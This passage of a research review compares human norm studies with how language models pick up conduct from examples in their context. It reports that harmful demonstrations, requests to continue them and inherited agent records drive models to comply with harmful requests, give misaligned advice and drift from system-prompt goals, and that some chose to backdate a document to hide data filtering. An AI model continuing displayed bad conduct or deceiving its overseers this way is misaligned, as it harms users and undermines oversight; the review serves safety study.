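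The equation also predicted how models took up harmless traits such as an interest in science, though less accurately, with a correlation of 0.87. It did better, at 0.96, on a task in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for good and bad financial news, which took many more examples than the characters did. Larger model size greatly reduced the number of examples needed, and Llama-3.1-70B began to match a character after only a few. Eight hard-coded answers could therefore be far too few to affect one model and more than enough for another.

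### What training changes

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used a related formula in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* to study how safety training changes the curve. They describe a model as having several possible behaviours. Its probability for the next answer is an average over those behaviours, weighted by how likely each one is given the examples so far. Training could change the curve by lowering the prior probability of a bad behaviour or by weakening the model's knowledge of how to carry it out.

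They compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained only on text prediction and one that had also been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Instruction tuning had lowered the prior of harmful answers and undesirable characters, but with enough examples the weight on the bad behaviour rose close to its maximum in both versions. Anil and colleagues had found much the same in Claude 2.0. Ordinary safety training made bad behaviour less likely at the start but did not reduce α, the speed of learning from demonstrations. Training on contexts that contained up to ten bad examples followed by a good response did not reduce α either. This corresponds to moving from the middle column to the right-hand one in the table above.

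Training can do more than lower a prior. Arora and colleagues also built toy models, trained them on artificial sequences from five generators, and then trained them further to favour one generator. Small amounts of ordinary fine-tuning mainly changed the prior. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output, changed the model's knowledge of all five generators, including the favoured one. The finding about Llama therefore concerns the amount and kind of training that Llama received. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers may have done too little instruction tuning, relative to the first stage of training, to change more than the prior.

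The shape of the curve does not prove that models reason by Bayes' rule, because other formulas fit it about as well. On seven open models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve with no theory behind it and 0.168 for a power law. The Bayesian formula was better at prediction. When fitted to only the first 5% of the curves from the toy models, it predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. Arora and colleagues therefore claim only that real models behave compatibly with Bayesian learning, not that they are Bayesian learners.

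Focus theory predicts the direction of the change, but not how many pieces of litter are needed to produce it or where the rise levels off, so it gives no curve to compare with these. Even on the dirtiest path in the amusement park, fewer than half of the visitors littered, whereas models adopted the displayed conduct almost completely on some tasks. People differ in how much they care about litter, and a model answering the same kind of question repeatedly has no such variety.

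The two accounts also treat a standing commitment differently. Kallgren and colleagues found that people's commitments mattered only when the norm was in focus. In the Bayesian equation, the prior, which corresponds to the commitment, matters at every point on the curve and matters most when the context is empty.

### One bad example among good ones

The accounts conflict over the effect of a single violation. Bigelow and colleagues tested only contexts in which every example agreed, but their formula extends to mixtures because the evidence depends on the number of examples that fit the character minus the number that do not. If someone replaces one of eight honest solutions in a coding agent's record with a hard-coded answer, the odds that the agent hard-codes the next answer roughly double, using the same illustrative gain and α as before, though they remain small. Focus theory allows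 these odds to fall, but the formula does not under any setting in which examples have an effect.

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, come close to testing this. They gave four open models between 4 and 128 examples of an assistant doing what a user asked. The requests were harmful in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the examples and harmless in the rest. The models then received one of 1,404 new harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more often as the harmful share rose. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied whatever the mixture.

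The smallest mixture contained three harmless examples and one harmful one, the closest the experiment comes to one piece of litter on a clean floor. Dai and Patel report no dip in compliance there, but they tested the five shares together, not this step alone. The comparison with litter is also loose, because they placed the harmful example last, where it had the most influence, and because the harmless examples gave the assistant nothing to refuse and so did not show it keeping the rule. A better test would compare a mixture of seven refusals and one harmful answer with eight refusals.

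*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of bad conduct in a record more finely, though the only bad conduct was wrong arithmetic. The experimenters gave a model a list of words, each with a number attached, and the model kept a running total as they named one word after another. They rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy on the hundredth turn. Accuracy fell consistently as the share of errors rose, with no sign that a few mistakes made a model more careful. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were near perfect after a record without errors, but they too did worse when the record contained errors.

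Nobody approves of wrong sums, and the prompt asked for correct ones, so it is hard to see how a norm could explain the errors. Sinha and colleagues think the models were continuing the text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake likely. Plain copying of this kind predicts their results. The result may not carry over directly to agents that act on files or websites. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) objects that the inserted histories had no environment behind them, so the experiment could not separate the effect of an error in the record from the effect of that error's lasting consequences.

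### Good examples among bad ones

Dai and Patel also held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. Llama and Gemma then complied with harmful requests less often, while OLMo showed no detectable change and GPT-OSS-20B complied slightly more. The harmless examples came before the harmful ones, so greater distance between the harmful examples and the final request cannot explain the drop in Llama and Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that these two models infer a helpful and harmless character from the harmless examples, even though most of those examples had nothing to do with safety.

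The effect of such examples seems to depend on the model's training. Dai and Patel repeated the experiment on versions of OLMo that its developers had published from successive training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, harmless examples made the model *more* willing to comply with harmful requests, as if it had learned from them that the assistant does whatever people ask. This effect disappeared after direct preference optimisation.

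The order of the examples also mattered. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples in five orders. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came just before the new request. Moving them to the beginning reduced it by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. An account that only counts evidence cannot explain this without an extra rule that recent examples weigh more, because the totals are the same in any order. Focus theory fits the result more easily if "in focus" means "most recent", but a general bias towards recent text would also produce it.

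Whether a few refusals can offset many harmful examples also seems to depend on their position. When Anil and colleagues put refusals before a run of 205 harmful examples, harmful responses fell only from 61% to 54%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) tested one fixed example of safe conduct against 32 to 256 harmful ones. The safe example worked best at the very end of the context, and its effect did not weaken as the number of harmful examples grew. If the example is a refusal, it both shows good conduct and expresses disapproval, as did the stranger who picked up a bag in the littered parking lot, so its success cannot be attributed to a descriptive norm alone.

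Models can evidently copy the form of the examples without copying the assistant's conduct in them. Dai and Patel began every example answer with a fixed phrase, such as "Answer:", and checked whether the models used it. Llama opened 87% of its refusals with "Answer:", even though the assistant in the examples had complied. Gemma often used the demonstrated openings when it complied but almost never when it refused.

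### How newer models respond

Some models from 2026 do not follow the 2024 curve. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of reckless advice on a narrow subject and looked for broad misalignment, meaning bad answers to unrelated questions. With examples of bad financial advice, the effect in Gemini 3.1 Pro was strongest at two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts, as the model refused more often. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. Smaller open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even at 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent.

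This outcome is harder to produce than the one in the earlier experiments. A model might give more reckless financial advice after seeing examples of it without becoming reckless about friendship, so these null results do not show that the newer models ignore demonstrations altogether. The low compliance of GPT-OSS-20B is more direct evidence of resistance, because the examples and the final request in that test were of the same kind.

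The Bayesian equation can describe a model that never responds to the examples, by giving it an extremely low prior or a gain near zero. It cannot describe Gemini, whose response rises and then falls as examples are added, because with only two possibilities every further consistent example must raise the odds of the displayed character. Adding a third possibility, that someone is attacking the model, would fix this. Safety training now often includes long runs of harmful examples. A model trained this way could treat such a run as evidence of an attack and refuse, so eight examples might be more dangerous than a hundred.

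## When does a model treat an example as conduct to continue?

A developer can put the same reckless financial advice into a model's context as a sample reply, a document to consult, an earlier answer by the assistant or the output of a search tool. On the psychologists' account, the choice of form should matter a good deal, because it can draw attention to the conduct (prediction 2) and determines who displayed it (prediction 5). If only the amount of bad conduct on display mattered, the form should make little difference, since the model reads almost the same words each time.

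Liu and colleagues kept the harmful answers fixed and varied how the model received them. They measured broad misalignment, so their results also bear on whether displayed conduct carries over to new settings (prediction 4). Researchers first noticed broad misalignment after fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Later work produced a similar spread with examples in the context and no training.

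### Demonstrations and documents

Liu and colleagues drew ten sets of eight harmful answers from a public collection for each of two subjects, risky finance and extreme sports. In the demonstration version, each answer followed the question that had prompted it, and the context ended with an empty response slot for the model to fill. In the document version, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts, without the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 questions, most of them on other topics, such as its wishes or its philosophy. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

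After demonstrations, 30.6% of replies were misaligned for finance and 32.3% for sports, compared with 0.6% and 0.8% after documents. The gaps were 30.0 and 31.6 percentage points, with a margin of about ten points either way, and all ten sets showed a gap in both subjects. Human raters who did not know which version had produced each reply found much the same difference in a sample of 320. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home, whereas after the documents it suggested learning a few phrases of the local language.

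Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical danger, so part of the effect might have been ordinary imitation on a related subject. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 35 questions unrelated to finance, physical risk, medicine, crime or people in acute distress. The gaps hardly shrank, to 27.4 points with finance demonstrations and 30.0 with sports demonstrations. The demonstrations raised misalignment on 21 of the 35 questions for finance and 22 for sports, so the gaps did not come from a few odd questions. With 35 new questions and four different layouts, the gaps ranged from 51 to 68 points, although these questions came from sets designed to draw out bad traits.

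### Which cue makes the difference?

The demonstration version includes questions, response labels and an empty slot, while the document version has a heading that presents the material as reference. To separate the effects of these features, Liu and colleagues presented the same eight financial answers in eight formats and collected 128 replies for each format.

| Presentation of the eight answers | Misaligned replies |
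|---|---|
| Demonstrations with an empty slot | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without the heading | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue their style | 68.0% |

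The question-and-answer layout evidently has no effect on the model's conduct by itself, and a log of what an assistant said has very little. A request to continue the text has a large effect, even when the text is a document, which otherwise had no effect. This is continuation framing, in which the context presents the text as conduct to continue rather than information to consult.

Labelling the answers as other people's cases worked almost as well as labelling them "negative examples", even though only the second label expresses disapproval. Either label may work simply because it stops the answers from looking like conduct to continue. The "negative examples" result therefore may not support prediction 3, that visible disapproval offsets displayed conduct, although the label resembles the swept litter in the garage experiment by Cialdini and colleagues.

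Liu and colleagues also tested whether a request to continue makes a model's answers worse whatever text it refers to. They replaced the harmful documents with sound advice on the same subjects, matched in length to within two words. On the 35 unrelated questions, harmful documents with the request produced 54.3% misaligned replies for both finance and sports. Without the request, they produced 0% for finance and 1.4% for sports. Safe documents produced none, with or without the request. Almost all the misalignment therefore required both harmful content and a cue to continue it. Matching the lengths was a sensible precaution. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that broad misalignment after fine-tuning is highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data, and that models' apparently rapid recovery from it largely disappeared once the researchers controlled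 for response length.

The same contrast appeared in a more realistic setting, where Gemini answered finance or sports questions with documents that a search system retrieved from a collection that was half harmful and half safe. When the prompt presented the retrieved text as evidence, 1.0% of its finance answers and 2.6% of its sports answers were unsafe. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the behaviour in the same text, the figures rose to 18.8% and 54.5%. Unsafe behaviour spread less to unrelated questions in this setting, and for finance the spread was too small to distinguish from chance.

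### Attention or instruction?

Continuation framing resembles normative focus in that a request to continue should strengthen whichever conduct is on display, good or bad, as the dropped handbill did in the hospital garage. Liu and colleagues could observe this effect only for harmful conduct. Gemini gave no misaligned replies after safe documents even without the request, so the request could not reduce them further. Testing whether it also strengthens good conduct would require a model that misbehaves fairly often to begin with.

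A bigger obstacle to attributing the result to attention is that the prompts asked for imitation. They told Gemini to keep the response pattern, style, attitude and decision rule of the text. Prediction 2 was that directing a model's attention to examples should increase their influence even if nobody asks the model to imitate them. A proper test would tell the model to read the answers carefully and say nothing about following them. The document version comes closest, since it offers the answers as material to consult, and it had almost no effect. The garage is a poor match for prompts that ask for imitation, because nobody asked the drivers who saw its littered floor to litter.

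Liu and colleagues write that continuation framing makes the harmful behaviour "locally normative". In the psychologists' terms, the request to continue is closer to an injunctive norm than to a shift of focus, because someone is asking for the conduct and so presumably approves of it. Liu and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, generic instruction following. A model that does as it is told will continue either bad or good answers when asked to, as happened with the harmful and safe documents.

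Instruction following explains the original demonstrations less well, because they contained no request. It can explain them only if an empty slot after eight question-and-answer pairs counts as an implicit instruction. That reading is reasonable, since developers use demonstrations for this purpose, but it broadens the idea of an instruction so much that it is hard to distinguish from a displayed norm.

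Evidence from inside a model does not yet separate the two accounts. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, Liu and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that marked the combination of harmful content and a request to continue. Steering the model along this direction did not reliably change its behaviour, so the direction cannot yet serve as the independent measure of focus that the theory needs.

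### Who displayed the conduct?

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues placed the harmful answers in a real multi-turn history. In one version the answers were the assistant's own earlier turns, and in the other they were tool output. They tested each version with and without a final request to continue the preceding pattern. The experiment used Gemini and Grok 4.1, a model from xAI, and each reported figure is based on 105 replies.

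| Model and subject | Assistant history | Assistant history, with request | Tool history | Tool history, with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed both kinds of history when asked, while Grok followed the assistant's turns and mostly ignored the tool's. In one reply after a tool history, Grok explicitly refused the request, writing "I must decline to continue this pattern", and recommended rehabilitation for criminals. After the matching assistant history, it recommended executing all of them. The difference in Grok is large, but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The figures for Gemini are probably too low, because a human rater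 judged all 11 sampled replies after the request to be misaligned, while the automatic judge flagged only two.

Grok's behaviour counts against the simplest instruction-following explanation, because the same request had different effects depending on whose conduct it referred to. It fits prediction 5 only loosely, because that prediction concerned peers with the same job as the model, and a search tool does a different job. Developers also train models to distrust instructions that arrive through tools, because attackers can plant text on websites. Grok may have learned to be wary of text from tools without distinguishing between one agent's conduct and another's.

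In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) varied a character's past conduct but not the channel through which the model learned of it. They asked eight small open models to play a named character, such as Alex, who had to choose among three actions. In one case, a utility company had credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and Alex could return all of it, half or nothing. Before choosing, the model read one line about something unrelated that Alex had done the week before. Compared with a neutral event, a good deed raised the probability of the most moral choice by 9.7 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and by about four points or less in the other models.

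La Cava and Tagarelli then attributed the same good deed to somebody else. Its effect became detectably smaller in four of the eight models, which kept between 44% and 67% of the original effect, measured in log odds. In those four, another person's conduct, which is closer to a true descriptive norm, had less influence than the character's own past. Some of the influence of examples may therefore come from keeping a character consistent. The study tested only old models of at most nine billion parameters, and only the good deed of a single acquaintance.

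### Which models respond?

Susceptibility to the demonstrations varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies to 10.9% of questions after demonstrations of financial advice and 12.5% after demonstrations of false beliefs. Kimi K2.5 reached 6.2% after false beliefs, but financial advice had almost no effect on it. Gemini's response weakened in longer contexts, but this may be due to the particular examples added rather than the length, because Liu and colleagues tested it with only one collection of examples.

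The null results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 come from a short screening test with 32 replies per condition. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, close to the rate that Grok showed in the full test. The screening test also used demonstrations alone, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never received the explicit request that had sharply raised Gemini's figures.

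No other team seems to have repeated these experiments directly. The closest parallel is *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026), which tested 17 models on 100 short scenarios. In each scenario, an agent had already taken three harmful actions, such as buying a leaked exam paper and studying from it. The model then chose the next step from two safe and two unsafe options. The system prompt was either neutral or contained one extra sentence requiring the model to stay consistent with the strategy in the history.

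GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose an unsafe step with the neutral prompt, but chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios when the extra sentence was added. When all three earlier actions were safe, the same sentence had little effect, and no model chose an unsafe step more than 8% of the time. Harmful conduct and a demand to continue it were again dangerous mainly in combination. These models are the same as, or closely related to, those that Liu and colleagues' demonstrations had failed to sway, so their resistance to examples evidently does not extend to an explicit order. Some of the unsafe choices went beyond continuing the earlier conduct. When an advisor asked a student for raw data that the student had been quietly filtering, nine models chose to backdate a document so that the filtering looked planned.

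The exact percentages are tentative because Rodríguez Salgado wrote the scenarios, was the only person to rate the harm of each option, and ran each scenario once per condition with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a later experiment that used the all-harmful history with the extra sentence again, Claude Opus 4.7 chose unsafe steps about 70% of the time, compared with 91% in the main test. The instruction to be consistent also came from the high-priority system prompt, so the result is stronger evidence that models follow instructions than that they adopt the norms displayed in a conversation.

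Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, chose an unsafe step in 76% of scenarios with the neutral prompt, and in 47% when Rodríguez Salgado shuffled the order of the options. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, at most 4.8% of the same model's replies were misaligned after an assistant history without a request. The most likely reason is that Rodríguez Salgado asked for the next step in the same situation, while Liu and colleagues asked about something unrelated. Gemini seems to continue a course of action without being told to, but to need a further cue before it applies the attitude behind it to new subjects. The coding agent's ninth task closely resembles the eight before it, so Rodríguez Salgado's figures are the better guide to what Gemini would do there.

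Smaller models mostly did not follow the order to be consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose unsafe steps in 14% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 nano in 7%. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that stronger models are better at extrapolating from demonstrations, including bad ones. But *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested how models respond once a misaligned course of action is already under way, found that release date predicted their conduct better than size did. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misaligned action in about 94% of cases and Claude 4.5 Haiku in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

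Haiku 4.5 resisted the instruction better than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which are newer, so age cannot explain the difference. The two findings are compatible if recent training has taught models to drop bad conduct on their own, while the strongest models resume it when told to because they are better at following instructions.

### Spread to unrelated questions

Prediction 4 was that displayed conduct should lose most of its effect in a new setting, while approval and disapproval should keep theirs. The good example in the experiments by Reno and colleagues did not carry over to a new setting, but eight pieces of advice about money changed what Gemini said about loneliness and philosophy. Removing the related questions barely reduced the gap. The Gemini result counts against the first half of the prediction. The second half remains open because Liu and colleagues did not test whether condemning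 reckless advice on one subject leads to more careful answers on another.

People differ less from models here than the littering experiments suggest. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, hung flyers on bicycles parked in an alley in the Dutch city of Groningen, next to a sign forbidding graffiti. When the walls were clean, 33% of the cyclists littered. When graffiti covered them, 69% did. In a second experiment, 82% of people squeezed through a forbidden gap in a fence when they saw bicycles illegally locked to it, compared with 27% otherwise. Keizer and colleagues argue that seeing one broken rule weakens people's general concern to act appropriately, so they act more on convenience or gain. On this view, seeing one violation can lead people to commit a different one.

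Goerg, Himmler and König (2024) measured the limits of such spread in a laboratory experiment reported in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*. Participants saw whether another person had lied about a dice roll for money. Seeing a liar increased rule-breaking by 20.6 percentage points on the same dice task and by 19.7 points on a different task whose rule other people had rated as similar. On a less similar task, waiting at virtual traffic lights, the increase was 6 points and was not statistically significant. Seeing a liar did increase rule-breaking at the traffic lights when participants first had a chance to cheat at dice themselves. In a field experiment, workers who had read about celebrities evading tax stole more pens from their desks but worked just as hard.

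If models resemble people in this respect, misalignment should fade as questions become less like the examples. This happens after fine-tuning. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the harmful training data in the original model's internal representations. The further away a prompt was, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When they instead prompted a model to take on an evil character, distance made no difference.

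Examples in the context could work like an assigned character, which affects replies on every subject, or like a descriptive norm, which applies only in a particular place. The results changed little between the full set of questions and the 35 unrelated ones, which suggests that distance from the examples matters little, as with an assigned character. Liu and colleagues also found that describing a reckless character, with no examples, produced 68.8% misaligned replies in the finance version, about as many as harmful documents with a request to continue. Both results favour the idea that Gemini treats the examples as evidence about which character to play. But removing related questions is a crude way to measure distance. Ranking all the questions by their similarity to the examples, as Li and colleagues did for fine-tuning, would be a much better test.

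## What happens when the record of conduct contradicts the stated rule?

In the ninth task, the system prompt forbids hard-coding and the record contains eight examples of it. Most experiments with demonstrations included no such rule, so they were poor tests of prediction 3, that visible disapproval offsets the effect of displayed conduct. A system prompt rule is a general prohibition, which should work less well than a specific reproach.

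Researchers have studied this conflict mainly as goal drift, in which an agent departs from the goal set by its system prompt during a task. Goal drift differs from persona drift, in which a model loses its character.

### A fund manager under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated hedge fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each step, representing one quarter, the agent received a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts. It could look up emissions and buy and sell stocks. The fast-growing stocks were the polluting ones, so no purchase could serve both goals.

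News articles and emails argued for the other goal. An agent minimising emissions might read that the fund's low returns were hurting pensioners. No message ordered it to change its goal, but once it began buying the wrong stocks, further articles praised the fund's new direction.

Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run without such messages. If the agent put 80% of its available money into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score was 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum. They used 20 random seeds per setting and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all long since superseded.

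When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores ended between 0.51 and 0.93 for profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for emissions. A more emphatic prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal", with an instruction to spend the whole budget on profit and ignore emissions completely. The emissions prompt had a matching addition. With these additions, drift fell significantly in every model under both goals, and little remained. The relative change was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, which had both scored above 0.9 with the plain profit prompt.

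Emphasis may not explain the difference, because the longer prompt also changes what the rule permits. A manager told only to maximise profits could reasonably give some weight to stakeholders' complaints about pollution, but the added sentences rule this out. To isolate emphasis, an experiment would have to repeat the short rule more forcefully without adding to its content.

### Distance from the rule or examples in the record?

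The emphatic prompt worked less well when the agent had to change goals. In this version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund held $5 billion, then switch at once to minimising emissions and sell its polluting stocks. The agent had obeyed the prompt up to the switch, so every earlier trade on its record was an example of what the prompt now forbade.

Agents drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 steps. Agents were also worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones.

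A longer profit phase puts both more text and more examples of profit-seeking between the instruction and the decision. To separate the effects of the two, Arike and colleagues first replaced the whole phase with one user message that repeated a single token to the same length. Drift was much lower, apart from Haiku's failure to sell, and barely rose as the filler grew. This goes against the simplest version of prediction 2, in which a rule loses influence as any material accumulates after it.

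They then kept the user messages but replaced the agent's responses and tool calls with strings of random characters. Drift rose with the number of meaningless responses, especially in the models that had drifted most in the original experiment. They read this as evidence that agents match patterns in the record, though they called the evidence "only suggestive" because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

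If this interpretation is right, copying explains the behaviour better than norms do, because random characters are not evidence of a sensible action and nobody approves of them. The score also counts a failure to invest as drift, so an agent that only produced more gibberish would score close to 1 even if it did not prefer profit. The result suggests that a record can disrupt an agent's conduct even when it displays no alternative goal.

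### Taking over from a weaker model

Arike and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue records written by GPT-4o mini. Claude then made some wrong purchases, which it had never done when continuing its own records, but most of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to newer models, using a prompt that emphatically set a profit goal, pressure towards low emissions and ten seeds per setting. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted, while the newer models showed almost no drift.

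Menon and colleagues next had each newer model continue the same 30-step run, in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, for ten more steps. The system prompt still set profit as the goal. The table shows the results of this test and two further ones.

| Model | After taking over GPT-4o-mini's record | After a reversal of its own goal | When a user contradicted the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept to the goal | Adopted the new goal | Always followed the system prompt |
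| GPT-5-mini | Kept to the goal | Adopted the new goal | Always followed the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually named the goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted the new goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Adopted the new goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually named the goal but pursued it poorly | Mostly adopted the new goal | Did better than without reasoning |
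| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Drifted to some extent | Kept the old goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Kept the old goal | Did best after the GPT models |

Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had ignored the emails and articles for 30 steps, but they were swayed by another model's trades. Menon and colleagues also had models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had gone through a version of the experiment in which the goal changed. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift after the longest of these records, which had a 32-step first phase.

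This does not cleanly pit a descriptive norm against an injunctive one, because the record showed approval as well as conduct. As in the original simulation, messages praised the fund once GPT-4o-mini began to drift. After taking over, Qwen3-235B cited the fund's "positive recognition" for its community standards while defending its green investments. A proper test of prediction 3 would need a record that contains an objection to each wrong trade. Vaid's experiment with submissions labelled "accepted" or "rejected" comes closer to this.

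In the goal-reversal test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps. Menon and colleagues then edited the system prompt to demand low emissions, without telling the model, and had it continue for ten more steps with messages now arguing for profit. The model therefore seemed, from the record, to have broken its only rule for 15 steps. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning wrote that it had "been doing the complete opposite of my mandate" and resolved to sell its polluting stocks. Without reasoning, the same model kept ranking stocks by growth.

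Menon and colleagues suspected that models would follow their own records more closely than another model's. The reversal test cannot show this, because they did not repeat it with another model's record of the same trades.

Reasoning before acting helped Claude in all three tests, but it did not make Gemini more willing to put the system prompt above a user's order. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that thinking mode also removed the effect of earlier errors on running sums. Sinha and colleagues found that merely prompting models to check their own work did not fully remove that effect. A model that reasons may be more likely to return to the instruction before it acts, which would fit the idea that a rule works when the model attends to it. But reasoning also makes models better at the task, so these results cannot establish that attention to the rule made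 the difference.

### A contrary order and a contrary record

Developers often check whether an agent respects its system prompt by giving it a contrary instruction. Menon and colleagues did this in the last test in the table, where a user message after the system prompt told the agent to minimise emissions. They added no other pressure and counted a run as obedient if its average drift over ten steps stayed below 0.2.

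How well a model resisted the user did not reliably predict how it handled a contrary record. Qwen3-235B resisted the user better than any other model outside the GPT family, but it adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift and kept pursuing its own old goal after the system prompt changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user, but it switched goals reliably when the system prompt changed. Only the two GPT models did well on all three tests.

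A contrary order is an instruction from an identifiable source, so a model trained to rank sources can recognise the conflict and apply the ranking. This doesn't work for a record of conduct, which contains no instruction to rank. OpenAI's Model Spec gives earlier assistant messages no authority, but they can still change what a model does next. A model may therefore refuse an order to break a rule and still follow a record in which the rule is broken. A developer who tested Qwen3-235B only with contrary orders would have overestimated how safe it was to have it take over a long task halfway through.

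Bicchieri and Xiao's players also gave more weight to what they expected others to do than to what others approved of, though nobody in charge had given them instructions. The table has only seven entries, too few to establish how weakly the tests are related. Menon and colleagues suggest that some models obeyed the user to be helpful, or because they recognised a test and tried to appear flexible.

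### Imitation or inertia?

When given GPT-4o-mini's longest records, most models correctly stated that profit was now the goal and spent each new budget on profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the green stocks they had inherited. Qwen3-235B did the same after its own first phase, in which it had bought green stocks as instructed. It called two of them prime candidates for sale but kept them, saying it had "no explicit sell orders", even though its system prompt told it to reallocate everything it held.

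The scoring makes it hard to tell this inertia apart from imitation. Menon and colleagues measured the state of the whole portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that do not, and T is the total. Suppose the earlier model put 30 equal budgets into the wrong stocks, and its successor puts the next ten into the right ones and sells nothing. If prices stay the same, A is 10, M is 30 and T is 40, so the score is 0.75. An agent that copied its predecessor's trades exactly would score 1. Both scores look like serious drift, although the first agent bought only the right stocks.

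The direction of change in the drift score is more informative. If an agent only neglects to sell old stocks, its score falls as new purchases accumulate. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally increased drift, which requires new wrong trades. This is much better evidence of imitation than the behaviour of models that stated the right goal but left the old stocks alone.

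Arike and colleagues tested inertia directly in the older models. At the end of the profit phase, they emptied the agent's context but left its portfolio and system prompt in place. Drift no longer rose with the length of the profit phase, and purchases barely changed. So the record itself, not just the stocks, seems to have caused the trend. Menon and colleagues did not repeat this test, so it is unclear how much newer models would still drift after their context was emptied.

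The second simulation gives indirect evidence. An agent managed the queue in a hospital emergency room, with instructions to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of their condition. Messages about deaths and bad publicity pushed it to put the sickest first. Drift was the number of patient pairs in the wrong order divided by the maximum possible number.

Most models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's record in this task. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after the takeover under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning failed to recover fully after the version with a change of goal. Menon and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the task is simpler. Patients also leave the queue at most steps, and the agent can immediately re-sort those who remain, so its predecessor's mistakes affect it much less than they affect a fund manager.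 If inertia caused much of the drift in the fund, that would explain the better recovery here.

These results come from small samples. The hospital simulation used five seeds per setting, and the fund results varied considerably between runs. The ten runs that followed the takeover under pressure also shared a single GPT-4o-mini transcript, so the seeds changed only what came after it. Both simulations had the agent choose between two opposed goals, with a right answer at every step. An agent with several legitimate aims might drift more, because each departure would be easier to justify, and its drift would be harder to measure.

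### Values that oppose the rule

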